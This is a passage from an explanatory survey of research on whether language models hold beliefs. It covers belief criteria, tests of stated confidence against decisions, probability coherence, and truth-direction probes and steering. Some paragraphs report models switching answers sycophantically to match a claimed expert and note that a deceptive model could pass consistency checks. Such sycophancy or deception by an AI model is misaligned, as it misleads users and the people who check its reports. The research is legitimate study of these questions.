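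**Uniformity** means that the same way of reading the marker should work across subjects. Suppose true statements about cities lie at one end of a direction in activation space, and true statements about numbers lie at the other. Researchers who learned to read the model's beliefs about cities would then get its beliefs about numbers backwards.

Herrmann and Levinstein say that uniformity is a practical requirement, meant to make the marker useful to researchers. They accept that a model that tracked truth in a more piecemeal way would still have beliefs in some sense, and that better tools might reveal order in a system that now looks disorderly. Uniformity therefore seems to be a condition more for measuring beliefs than for having them. A person whose brain stored geography and arithmetic in completely different ways would still have beliefs about both.

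**Use.** The marker has to affect what the model writes in the way a belief would. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, someone who wants to save money asks whether to buy a record player for $50 or a similar one for $75. Researchers alter the model's activations so that the marker for "75 is bigger than 50" changes from true to false. If the model then recommends the $75 player, saying it is cheaper, it was probably using the marker.

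A marker could meet the first three criteria and fail this one. Suppose a probe correctly classifies sentences about cities, plants and arithmetic, and its readings stay the same when researchers reword a sentence and reverse when they negate it. The researchers flip the marker for "75 is bigger than 50", but the model still recommends the $50 player. Flipping the marker for hundreds of other sentences doesn't change the model's answers either. Unless a second mechanism compensates for the change, the probe has found information about truth that the model doesn't use.

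The 2024 preprint of *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* uses Othello-GPT, the network trained on board-game transcripts, to explain how this could happen. Suppose the network's activations recorded only the list of moves. A probe that had learned the rules during its own training could compute the positions of the pieces from that list, even if the network never represented the board. Interventions on Othello-GPT suggest that the network does represent the board, which the probe's accuracy alone could not show. Levinstein and Herrmann give a human parallel, in which someone accurately forecasts share prices by reversing the tips of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts rest entirely on what the uncle says, but they aren't what he believes.

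Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any model meets all four criteria. If no model does, they think it would probably not be very useful to talk about models' beliefs. The use criterion is the hardest to check, because a truthful model and a deceptive one would use the same true belief to write different things.

Representationalism also faces an older objection about beliefs that nobody has ever put into words. Most people believe that a giraffe is shorter than the Eiffel Tower, but few have ever thought about it, so it isn't obvious which internal state the belief could be. Representationalists can answer that people readily infer it from their stored beliefs. The problem is harder for a language model, because its activations for a sentence exist only while it is processing that sentence. A probe can show how the model treats the sentence at that moment, but not whether the model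 already had the belief.

### Starting from what chatbots do

In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), as Goldstein and Levinstein describe it, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever start from the observation that chatbots answer questions and make suggestions. They argue from these abilities that chatbots have beliefs and desires, without asking whether models satisfy a theory of belief. This approach has some appeal, because most of us are surer that ChatGPT has just answered our question than we are of any philosophical theory.

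Shanahan's earlier paper suggests a sceptical reply. We also say that a mail server won't talk to the network, but we don't mean it literally. When Bob answers Alice, he understands that she is asking him something and means to tell her. Shanahan denies that BOT does either. If answering a question requires this understanding and intention, a sceptic won't agree that chatbots answer questions. If it requires only producing suitable words, a railway timetable on a touchscreen answers questions too, and we don't credit it with beliefs.

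But the comparison with a mail server isn't entirely fair, because people do tell chatbots to try harder, and sometimes it works. Shanahan himself notes that models got better at reasoning problems when researchers told them to think step by step, and says this makes it very tempting to see them as human-like. Cappelen and Dever's starting point is therefore stronger for chatbots than for other machines, but they still need to explain what makes an answer more than a suitable string of words.

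### What would the believer be?

If a chatbot gives two users different dates for the Mona Lisa, it isn't clear that anything has contradicted itself. The same weights may have produced both answers, but in different conversations.

The believer might be the model's weights. People have standing beliefs, which they keep even while asleep, and current beliefs, which are in their minds at a given moment. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model's weights would store the standing representations, while its activations would be the current ones. This fits the way people talk about what GPT-4 or Claude "knows". But weights produce no behaviour until someone runs them on a text, and the same weights can produce opposite answers in different conversations. The weights alone are therefore a poor candidate for an interpretationist, who starts from behaviour.

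An instance, meaning the model in one particular conversation, is a better candidate for having beliefs. It can respond to evidence during the conversation, so it meets Helton's condition, and two instances can disagree without either being inconsistent. But a popular chatbot would then be millions of short-lived believers, and the question "What does this model believe about vaccines?" would have no single answer unless nearly all of its instances agreed. Counting instances separately also doesn't remove the inconsistency when one instance changes its answer halfway through a conversation for no good reason.

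The third candidate is the persona, the character that the model presents to the user. Shanahan explains how developers could get a conversation out of a system that only continues text. Before the user's question, they inserted a hidden passage that introduced a clever and knowledgeable AI agent called BOT and gave examples of its replies. The model then continued the script. BOT is a character in that script, and we can say what it believes without supposing that anyone really has the belief, as we do with Frodo. Post-training now makes the assistant's character much more consistent than a short passage could, so it might seem to be the same believer from one conversation to the next.

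A single instance can also write a debate between a flat-earther and an astronomer. It would be odd to say the instance believes both sides, and it seems more natural to attribute each view to a character. But then we need a reason to treat the assistant as a real believer and the flat-earther as fiction. One possible reason is that the network uses the same information about the earth to write both characters, including when it makes the flat-earther wrong. If so, a representationalist could say the instance believes the earth is round, whatever its characters say.

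Whether the believer is the model, the chatbot or a single instance depends partly on the account of belief. Goldstein and Levinstein think that questions about representation are mainly about the underlying model, and questions about action are mainly about the chatbot built on it. For experiments, the instance is the safest starting point, because researchers always record answers or activations for a particular text. A claim about the beliefs of the model as a whole generalises from instances, so it needs evidence from many conversations.

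### From belief to knowledge

AI researchers have often been more willing to say that a model knows something than that it believes it. In one common test, they take a fact from a database, give the model an unfinished sentence such as "The capital of Germany is", and say it knows the fact if it completes the sentence correctly. Fierro and colleagues compare this practice with five definitions of knowledge from philosophy. Four of them require belief, so under those definitions a model without beliefs couldn't know anything.

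The gap-filling test comes closest to Crispin Sartwell's view that knowledge is simply true belief. But Sartwell also thinks that no belief can stand on its own, which the test ignores. Fierro and colleagues try to capture this with a stricter notion, which they call belief+. A model has belief+ in p if

1. it gives p high confidence compared with the alternatives,
2. it also believes everything that follows logically from p, and
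3. it believes nothing that implies that p is false.

Taken literally, the second condition rules out people as well as models. Anyone who believed the axioms of arithmetic would have to believe every theorem that follows from them, including those no mathematician has yet proved. A looser definition, drawn from J. L. Austin, requires only that the model get relevant consequences right with reasonable probability. For example, a model that knows Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami should probably also be able to say that he lives in Miami.

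The traditional definition of knowledge is justified true belief. For a language model, Fierro and colleagues take justification to mean that researchers can at least partly interpret how the model reached its answer. The model might cite a source or set out its reasoning, but they say there is no agreement on which methods are good enough. Linda Zagzebski holds that knowledge comes from acts of intellectual virtue, which aim at the truth. Fierro and colleagues translate this, for a model, as a belief whose only motive is truthfulness. That would be hard to establish for a chatbot whose training also rewarded it for pleasing people.

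Timothy Williamson, by contrast, thinks knowledge is basic and that we should explain belief in terms of it. Fierro and colleagues suggest a model would know, in this sense, whatever is in its "knowledge bank". On the most extreme reading, this would include everything it writes. That reading conflicts with Williamson's own view that nobody can know something false, because chatbots often write false things.

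Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. The two groups preferred different definitions, and respondents disagreed about when a model can know something. The researchers think these disagreements stem from the definitions. A computer scientist who says that a model knows the capital of Germany and a philosopher who denies it may therefore expect the same answers from it. They could find out whether they do by agreeing on which rewordings of the question and which related facts the model would have to get right.

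## Does a model's behaviour show stable beliefs?

If a doctor thinks a patient probably has kidney disease, we can predict that she will give a high probability if asked how likely the disease is, order a test, and refuse to bet at even odds that the patient is healthy. Interpretationists attribute beliefs to a system when predictions like these succeed. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether such predictions succeed for language models.

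They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. In the first, the model reads a short profile of an American adult, including age, body mass index and any history of diabetes, and judges whether the person has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf, and judges whether one named player is a werewolf. In the third, it reads the materials of a social-science experiment and predicts whether the average result was higher in Condition A than in Condition B.

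The model answers 16 questions about each case. Three are about how likely something is, such as whether the patient has the disease. The model answers one with a number from 0 to 1, one on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one by choosing from five ranges. The other 13 questions require a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient or vote the player out.

### One number behind sixteen answers

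Smolin and Wilder suppose that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, underlies all 16 answers to a case. They interpret z as the model's degree of belief. They can't observe it, so they infer it from some of the answers and use it to predict the rest.

One number can predict anything if researchers are free to choose how to read it. The digits of z could simply spell out the answers, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Smolin and Wilder therefore allow only a simple link between z and the answer to yes-or-no question j:

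logit Pr(yes to question j | z) = α_j + β_j × logit(z), where β_j > 0

The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The values of α_j and β_j vary only with the question, and z varies only with the patient.

Because β_j is positive, a yes must become more likely as z rises. To see why, suppose a model favours screening people who have the disease and not screening people who don't. The expected advantage of screening is then

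z × (benefit of screening a sick person) − (1 − z) × (cost of screening a healthy one)

which grows with every increase in z. A model that screened patients at 10% and 60% but not at 30% couldn't be acting on its degree of belief with any fixed set of preferences.

Real choices are noisier than this, and β_j allows for that. If α_j is 1.39 and β_j is 1, the model is equally likely to say yes or no when z is 0.2, and at 0.3 it says yes 63% of the time. Multiplying both values by five leaves the tipping point at 0.2 but raises the chance of a yes at 0.3 from 63% to 94%. The larger β_j is, the closer the model comes to applying a strict cutoff.

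Twelve of the decisions come in matched sets of three, which present the same choice in different ways. One version is a bet that gains r points if the event occurs and loses one point if it doesn't. On average the bet is worth

z × r − (1 − z)

points, which is more than zero when z exceeds 1/(r + 1). For a model with z = 0.3, the bet loses 0.1 points on average at r = 2 and gains 0.5 at r = 4, so the model should refuse the first and accept the second.

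Another version gives the model a cutoff directly, with an instruction to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least, for example, 33.3% or 20%. The remaining version describes missing a sick patient as r times as bad as screening a healthy one. The expected loss is then z × r from not screening and 1 − z from screening, which gives the same cutoff as the bet. A model with z = 0.3 should therefore say no to all three versions at r = 2 and yes at r = 4. The experiment also used r = 9 and r = 19.

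### How well the number predicts

Smolin and Wilder predicted the 13 decisions from the three likelihood answers, and vice versa. They measured how often the predictions put two cases in the right order, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the most capable models, the scores were between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in the models' answers. Scores for weaker models were much lower. Adding a second hidden number for each case made no detectable difference.

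These predictions were easier to make because the researchers had already fitted α_j and β_j to the same kind of question. In a harder test, they fitted the equation on two of the three areas, using two of the three ways of presenting a decision, and then predicted decisions in the third area, presented the third way. The predictions remained highly accurate for the best models but got significantly worse for weaker ones, so an observer would have to learn the weaker models' habits again in each setting.

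For the best models, a single question asking directly for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. This worked less well for weak models, whose decisions were less coherent.

Weaker models also showed framing effects, changing their decisions when the same payoffs were presented differently. They often needed a higher probability to say yes when the choice was presented as a bet. These effects largely disappeared in the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder don't call the weaker models irrational, since people who dislike risk also treat bets differently. They suggest that these models have degrees of belief but don't hold them as probabilities. A person can likewise be consistently more worried about one patient than another without having a percentage in mind for either.

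A high prediction score doesn't by itself show that a model follows instructions. Because α_j can differ for each question, a model that always used a cutoff of 50% when the prompt said 20% would be just as predictable as one that used 20%. The evidence that the strongest models follow instructions comes from comparing their actual cutoffs with the ones in the prompts. Of the three models that Smolin and Wilder plotted, GPT-5.6 Terra matched the prompts' cutoffs most closely, followed by Qwen3 32B and then Gemma 3 4B.

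They also tested whether a degree of belief belongs to a model or to an instance. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate passages of reasoning about each of 30 cases, and asked for a probability five times after each passage. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case depended on which passage came before them. One instance might suspect a player after reasoning about the case, while another with the same weights cleared him. Still, answers given after one passage usually helped to predict answers given after another, so the instances had something in common. The fraction doesn't measure how large the variation was. If all 25 answers about a player fell between 0.28 and 0.32, the same split would hardly matter.

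### When decisions reveal more than the stated probability

An earlier study that Wilder also worked on, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), had less clear-cut results. The researchers described the same patient to a model in two separate conversations. In one they asked for the probability of a disease, and in the other they asked the model to diagnose the disease, rule it out or decline to decide. They tested GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on heart disease, diabetes, and two sets of child patients, one with fever and one with crying. Each test used 200 cases and five repetitions.

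Suppose a model reports a probability of 30% for 100 patients but diagnoses the disease in only 20 of them. If the 30% sums up everything the model has to go on, the disease should be as common among those 20 as among the other 80:

Pr(disease | stated probability, decision) = Pr(disease | stated probability)

If it is more common among the 20, the model's decisions used information that its stated probability left out. All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test.

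Most of the failures were fairly small. Yamin and colleagues trained a separate program to predict who was ill from the model's stated probability, then measured how much the error fell when they also gave the program the model's decision. The average reduction was about 5% for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 at its higher reasoning level, and 15% for Llama 4 Scout. The reduction was largest for heart disease, averaging 16% across the models. These averages are rough, and the one for DeepSeek R1 is compatible with no improvement.

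The team also tested whether decisions moved in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. They clearly did in 9 of the 16 combinations and clearly did not in one, Llama 4 Scout on fever. The other six results were compatible with decisions that sometimes stayed the same as the probability rose. Yamin and colleagues point out that if a model passes both tests, this means only that the tests haven't shown its report to be false, since a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could pass them too.

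Smolin and Wilder ran a version of the first test on their own data and found only small violations for the strongest models. But they used z, which they had inferred from all 16 answers, including the decision they were checking. A single stated probability provides less information, so the two results are compatible.

### Bets against a model's own forecast

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found a much wider gap between confidence and action. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They first asked each model how likely each event was, then, in a separate prompt, gave it an imaginary $100 and had it bet at odds taken from the site. If a model gives an event a 60% chance and the odds imply 45%, it should bet that the event will happen.

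No model bet in line with its stated confidence more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against theirs more often than not. Most of the models could work out a simple bet, since every model except Gemma 2 always picked the right side in a practice bet about a fair coin.

On the forecasting questions, however, some models may simply have backed the likelier outcome. A model that gives an event a 70% chance should bet against it if the odds imply 80%, even though it thinks the event will probably happen. The practice bet couldn't reveal this mistake because a fair coin has no likelier outcome. The odds are also evidence, so a forecaster who said 70% might sensibly change her mind on learning that the crowd says 90%. The prompt did include a warning that the market could be wrong and an instruction for the model to form its own estimate first.

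The bets themselves were stable. When Pal and colleagues changed the goal from making the most money on average to one that called for more cautious bets, the correlation between the sides a model took under the two goals was about 90%. Something consistent that the models' stated confidence didn't reflect was guiding the bets.

In another experiment, Pal and colleagues let models either answer a trivia question or use a search tool that always returned the right answer, and told them to search only if they were unsure. They scored whether a model searched less often as its confidence rose, with +1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. Most scores were positive but well short of 1, and a few were close to 0. The researchers also told models that their answers were wrong and checked whether the models stood by an answer more often when they were more confident in it. GPT-4o scored 0.84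 on this test and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44.

Good calibration, where a model's confidence matches how often it is right, was a weak predictor of consistency. How Pal and colleagues measured confidence made more difference. Averaged over the experiments, consistency was 0.61 when they counted how often a model repeated its answer over 100 tries, but only 0.36 when they asked the model for a probability. They suggest that these methods may measure a model's real confidence badly, or that the model may have no fixed confidence to measure. They suspect both are partly true.

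*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports a similar mismatch when wrong answers carry a penalty. The models' stated confidence was often a useful guide to whether they were right. But they kept answering even when the penalties were high, and lost far more than if they had declined whenever their stated confidence was too low to justify answering.

### Probabilities that don't fit together

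Someone's degrees of belief should also fit with one another and change sensibly with new evidence. The standard rule for changing them is Bayes' theorem:

Pr(disease | symptom) = Pr(symptom | disease) × Pr(disease) / Pr(symptom)

Suppose a model estimates that a patient has a 10% chance of having a disease, and that a certain symptom occurs in 80% of people with the disease and 20% of people without it. If the prompt then adds that the patient has the symptom, the model's estimate that the patient has the disease should rise to about 31%.

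In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) measured how far models depart from this rule, a distance they called the information processing gap. They compared several ways for a model to take evidence into account. Some gave nearly Bayesian results. Others seemed to rely on a rule of thumb that the model had learned, yet these often did better on the task.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic assumptions about the world are wrong. Suppose the model in the example raises its estimate to 50%, when its own figures imply 31%. If the symptom actually occurs in only 9% of people without the disease, 50% is almost exactly right, and using the model's own figures would have made the forecast worse. A model can therefore respond well to evidence even though the probabilities it states are inconsistent, but a user who relied on those probabilities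 to check its reasoning would be misled.

A simpler inconsistency occurs when a model gives a 60% chance that a share price will rise and a 50% chance that it won't. Someone could sell it a ticket on each outcome, for 60 and 50 cents, that pays a dollar if that outcome happens. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the model loses ten cents either way. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) calculated the largest guaranteed profit that someone could make from models' forecasts about share returns. The profit grew when the events had richer logical connections, and irrelevant details in the prompt could make it about ten times larger. This method can be used before anyone knows how the forecasts turn out.

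Models rarely break some basic rules of probability. Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is alone, and *OptimismBench* (2026) found no violations of this rule by Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini Flash 3 on 50 English items. The same models did badly on questions about which way a probability should move as some factor gets stronger. They got the direction wrong in 29% to 33% of cases in English, and Gemini got it wrong in 47% in Japanese. If the language of the question changes the answer, it is harder to attribute both answers to one underlying belief.

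Coherence also depends on whether a model can see its earlier answers. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that probabilities from separate conversations often broke basic rules, such as the rule that descriptions of the same event should get the same probability. Stronger models mostly followed the rules within one conversation, perhaps because they had a stable view, or perhaps because they could read their earlier answers and make the next one fit. It also reports that models updated poorly when they answered without reasoning first. By contrast, Smolin and Wilder's prompts all required the model to give its reasoning before its answer.

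A model can get worse at updating its beliefs over a long conversation. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) followed models through repeated rounds of games and found that their updates moved further from Bayes' theorem as play went on. In the early rounds, the updates researchers measured inside the models were much closer to the theorem than the models' stated updates.

### Do the findings conflict?

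Suppose a model gives a patient a 30% chance of kidney disease. It screens her when the cutoff for screening is 20%, declines when it is 33.3%, and makes the same choices when the decision is framed as a bet. It also puts her chance at 50% if she smokes and 40% if she doesn't. These figures can't all be right, because her overall chance has to lie between 40% and 50%. Yet the model would do well in Smolin and Wilder's experiment, which includes no questions about a patient's risk under different assumptions.

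Yamin and colleagues found this pattern in practice. They asked the same models for a patient's overall risk and for the risks with an extra detail about the patient filled in. The models' figures were much less consistent with each other than those of a simple statistical program, and models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well here. So a model can act on a probability without having probabilities that fit together. People often do the same, and we still say that they have beliefs.

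The results differ most on bets. In Smolin and Wilder's experiment, the strongest models mostly bet in line with their degree of belief, whereas the GPT models in Pal and colleagues' experiment often didn't. But the models differed in age and ability, with GPT-4o in the earlier study and GPT-5.6 in the later one. The bets differed too, because Smolin and Wilder's prompts gave the payoffs without saying what other forecasters thought. Running both tests on the same models would show which difference matters more. For now, the evidence supports a fairly narrow kind of stability, in which the best models treat the same evidence in much the same way across a range of questions.

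Differences in the models' age and ability probably account for some of the disagreement. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) cites earlier work in which larger models broke rules of logic and probability less often than smaller ones, and Smolin and Wilder's results follow the same trend. But more capable models aren't always more consistent. Gemini 2.5 Pro was less consistent than GPT-4o mini when users challenged their answers.

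### Predictability and belief

A bank's credit-scoring program might give each applicant one score and use it to decide on loans, credit limits and interest rates. We could predict all these decisions from the score, but few people would say that the program believes an applicant will default. A sceptic can say the same about z. Smolin and Wilder accept that someone could agree with all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

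An interpretationist could reply that the scoring program does only one job, while a language model can apply the same degree of belief to a bet, a medical decision or a question in plain words. This difference is real, but it doesn't fully answer the sceptic. Interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires together, and in most of the decisions the prompt supplies the goal by stating a cutoff, a payoff or a cost. The experiment shows that a strong model can act on a degree of belief for someone else's purposes, but it provides much less evidence about whether the model has purposes of its own.

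Some researchers think arguing over the word "belief" hinders research. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a satirical post on a statistics blog, Jessica imagines a speaker whose audience objects to the word "beliefs". The speaker offers one replacement after another, including "pseudo-probability vectors", and has only begun to describe a finding when the moderator ends the talk. One reader compared the research to a well-known 1987 study of how a man named Harold Zurcher decided when to replace bus engines. That study modelled his decisions successfully without anyone having to talk to him. Another reader objected that "belief" invites people to think of a chatbot as a person. In her replies, Jessica says she doesn't want people to use the word casually for whatever a model professes to believe, but that avoiding it is messy too.

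For a representationalist, the problem goes beyond the choice of word, because the 16 answers could fit together just as well without a lasting internal state. The prompts told the models to reason before answering, so a model could write "about 30%" in its reasoning and then compare that figure with the cutoff. It could produce a similar figure each time from the same patient profile, without having had any view of the patient before it started writing.

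## Can beliefs be found inside the network?

To find out whether a model has a view before it writes anything, researchers can examine its activations while it reads a statement. They use probes to look for an internal marker of truth that a representationalist could count as a belief.

### Training a probe

Researchers start with statements whose truth they already know. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) used 1,594 sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half false. They ran each sentence through Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model with 32 layers that each compute 4,096 numbers for every token. At a chosen layer, they kept only the numbers for the final full stop, because attention can carry information from the whole sentence to that token. Each sentence became a list of 4,096 numbers, h, labelled true or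 false.

The probe is another list of 4,096 numbers, w, which it uses to weight the first:

Pr(true | h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = w · (h − average h)

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. A program adjusts w until the true sentences in a training set of 1,116 score high and the false ones score low. The finished w is the truth direction for that layer. Researchers then test the probe on sentences it wasn't trained on, first from the same topic and then from others.

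Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC, which is the share of pairs, each with one true and one false sentence, in which the probe gives the true sentence the higher score. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that ranks every pair backwards has an AUROC of 0. On new sentences about cities, Poulis and colleagues' probes reached almost 1 from the fourth layer onward.

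Such a score meets the accuracy criterion on easy facts, but it doesn't show that the direction tracks truth. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, so that we could plot each sentence as a point. The first number is higher for true sentences, and the second is higher for sentences that often appear in the training text. If the true sentences in the probe's training set are also the common ones, they might lie around (3, 3) and the false ones around (1, 1). A probe could learn to add the two numbers and classify a sentence as true if the total is above 4. It would get every training sentence right but could misclassify true sentences that are rare and false ones that are common.

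| Sentence | Position | Total | Classified as | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (3, 3) | 6 | true | yes |
| Paris is in Peru | (1, 1) | 2 | false | yes |
| Bats are blind | (1, 4) | 5 | true | no |
| Gitega is in Burundi | (3, 0) | 3 | false | no |

A direction along the first axis would have classified all four correctly, but nothing in the training set would lead the program to choose it. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) acknowledge this problem with their own probes, which they trained on 800 true and 800 false statements and which may track how likely a statement is to appear in text. But they point out that probes of this kind have worked well on other sorts of statements.

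One result makes it less likely that probes track only how common a claim is. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with a popular falsehood. A probe for popular claims should do badly on these questions, but their best probes scored 0.96 or 0.97 in three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. However, they trained and tested the probes on different questions from the same set, so the probes could also have learned how its true answers are typically worded.

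### The trouble with "not"

Early work on probing shows how easily a probe can learn the wrong thing. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on labelled statements and reported high accuracy. Their data included "Penguins can fly" but no sentences like "Penguins cannot fly". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when they had trained the probes on some other negated sentences.

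Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to do without labels. Their method takes a statement x and its negation and looks for a probe p that satisfies

p(x) + p(not x) = 1

This works even for statements whose truth nobody knows. The number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or not even, so the probabilities of those two statements should add up to 1. A probe that gave every sentence 0.5 would also satisfy the equation, so the method has to favour definite answers too.

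Many properties other than truth also satisfy this consistency requirement. A probe that gave 1 to every sentence without "not" and 0 to its negation would satisfy it perfectly. Researchers can remove this difference by subtracting the average activation for each kind of sentence. It is harder to rule out a probe for what is true in some imaginary world, because a fully described world follows the same logic as ours. A probe for what is "true and commonly believed" is also harder to rule out. Herrmann and Levinstein found that Burns and colleagues' method also gave unreliable results with negated sentences.

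Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then showed that simple linear probes could carry over between topics and sentence structures. Yet the direction for sentences such as "Paris is in France" seemed to differ from the direction for their negated versions. In 2024, Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed an explanation that uses two directions. Let t be +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let s be +1 for a sentence without "not" and −1 for a sentence with it. Roughly,

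activation = average + t × G + t × s × P

G is a general truth direction, and P is one that reverses when the sentence contains "not". A probe trained only on sentences without "not" can't tell G and P apart, so it learns their sum. A true sentence with "not" lies at G − P from the average, and its score is

(G + P) · (G − P) = |G|² − |P|²

If G is longer than P, the score is positive and the probe is right. If P is longer, the probe gets negated sentences backwards. Training on both affirmative and negated sentences lets researchers separate G from P.

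Poulis and colleagues found both cases in the same network. At layer 7 of Llama 3.1 8B, P accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and G for about 10%. Probes trained on plain sentences at layers 4 to 10 got the negated ones almost entirely backwards, with an AUROC close to 0. At layer 12, the one Bürger and colleagues had studied, the two directions accounted for about a third each. After that, G accounted for the larger share, and a probe trained on plain sentences worked well on negated ones. This is what we would expect if the early layers encoded the link between Paris and France but not yet the effect of the word "not".

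In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that whether a probe works on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, using models from Llama 2 7B to Llama 3.1 70B. Poulis and colleagues report that Bao's team found the probes transferred well across simple logical changes but less well to quiz questions. However, Bao's team counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low bar because 0.5 is chance level.

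A probe trained on plain sentences can also handle two facts joined by "and", so current open models meet the simplest part of the coherence criterion in their later layers. They do much worse on sentences that require several steps. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by the names of five cities. A probe trained on these statements scored 0.82, but one trained on the same task with only two cities scored 0.57. Probes trained on single sums also did much worse on sums with two operations, and worse still on those with three.

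These failures may not mean the models are incoherent. A person who hasn't yet worked out (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) has no view on whether the answer is 13, and a model may not have one either by the time it reaches the full stop. Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether their models could answer the harder questions. The probes may also have struggled with the longer sentences simply because of their length.

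Few studies have tested whether probe readings can serve as degrees of belief. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe could get a perfect result while giving "Paris is in France" 0.6 and its negation 0.5, even though the probabilities of a statement and its negation should sum to 1.

### From one subject to another

The uniformity criterion requires one direction to work across subjects. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of statement: those true by definition, such as "A triangle has three sides", and those concerning facts about the world, logic, ethics or fiction. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the other four.

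The fictional statements included "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", which counted as true. A direction that classifies this as true, along with statements about the boiling point of water, tracks something broader than truth about the real world. It may track whether a statement is the correct thing to say on its topic. People also say it is true that Frodo carried the ring, but they know that he never existed. A single truth direction doesn't capture this difference between truth in a story and truth in the real world.

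The probes did badly when a model changed its answer to suit a user. Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again after a message in which a user claimed expertise and gave a preferred answer. They tested whether probes trained on the five ordinary kinds of statement could tell cases in which the model switched to the user's answer from cases in which it kept its own. The probes barely beat guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

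Ying and colleagues call these switches sycophantic lying, but in some of them the model may have changed its belief. If someone with a doctorate in mathematics says the answer is A, that is evidence for A. A probe that correctly detected the model's belief would then find no lie. Post-training also seems to lower the probes' scores on these cases. Probes trained on four of the ordinary kinds scored 0.74 in the base version of the 70B model and 0.62 in the chat version.

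When the team trained one probe on all their data, it did well on everything, including the sycophantic answers. They conclude that general truth directions exist alongside narrower ones, and that training on one subject often fails to find the general ones. They also raise the possibility that the general direction is a mixture of narrow ones. Either way, the probe needed examples of sycophantic answers before it could detect them, so researchers can't assume that it would detect a new kind of falsehood.

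Some earlier evidence against uniformity came from measuring the angle between truth directions for different tasks, which was often close to a right angle. Ying and colleagues argue that this measure is misleading, because activations hardly vary along most of their thousands of dimensions. They propose weighting the comparison by Σ, a table of how much the activations vary along each dimension and together:

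similarity(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

The directions (1, 5) and (1, −5) point almost opposite ways, with an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.92. But if the first coordinate has a variance of 1 across sentences and the second only 0.001, the two directions rank sentences in nearly the same order, and their similarity weighted by variance is 0.95. Across Ying and colleagues' datasets, the weighted measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary one.

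This also weakens one of Poulis and colleagues' findings. They compared probes trained on bare statements with probes trained on the same statements preceded by the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two directions were almost at right angles, but they used the ordinary measure. Their direct test is better evidence, because probes trained on bare statements did much worse at certain layers when the question was added. The wording of a prompt can therefore affect a probe's reading even when the statement stays the same.

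Adding an instruction to judge correctness sometimes helped probes transfer. At layer 25, probes trained on sums with two operations transferred only weakly to facts about cities when the model read bare statements, but they averaged 0.96 with the instruction. The instruction may lead the model to work out whether a statement is true when it otherwise wouldn't. If so, a probe on bare statements would miss some of what the model can judge.

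A truth direction can carry over to a different model. Sadeghi and Becker fitted a linear map between the activations of each pair of their three models, using neutral text with no labels for truth. They then used the map to move a probe from one model to the other. The moved probe kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the second model's own probe. The three models come from different companies, so this suggests that similar training leads networks to arrange information about truth in similar ways.

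### Reading a direction and pushing along it

Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by steering the model, which means adding a direction to its activations while it runs, as Anthropic's team did with the Golden Gate Bridge. Sadeghi and Becker's main result is that the direction found by the best truth probe is usually the wrong one to add, though it would be the obvious choice.

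The two-dimensional picture helps explain why. Suppose the average true sentence lies two units further along each axis than the average false one. Within each group, the first coordinate has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 9, and the two vary independently. The second coordinate is a noisy indicator of truth, so a good probe gives it little weight. The standard formula divides each difference between the averages by the variance of that coordinate, which gives weights of (2, 2/9). But moving a false sentence to where the true ones typically lie means adding (2, 2).

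Sadeghi and Becker tried a range of directions between these two extremes. In this example they would be

(2 / (1 + λ), 2 / (9 + λ))

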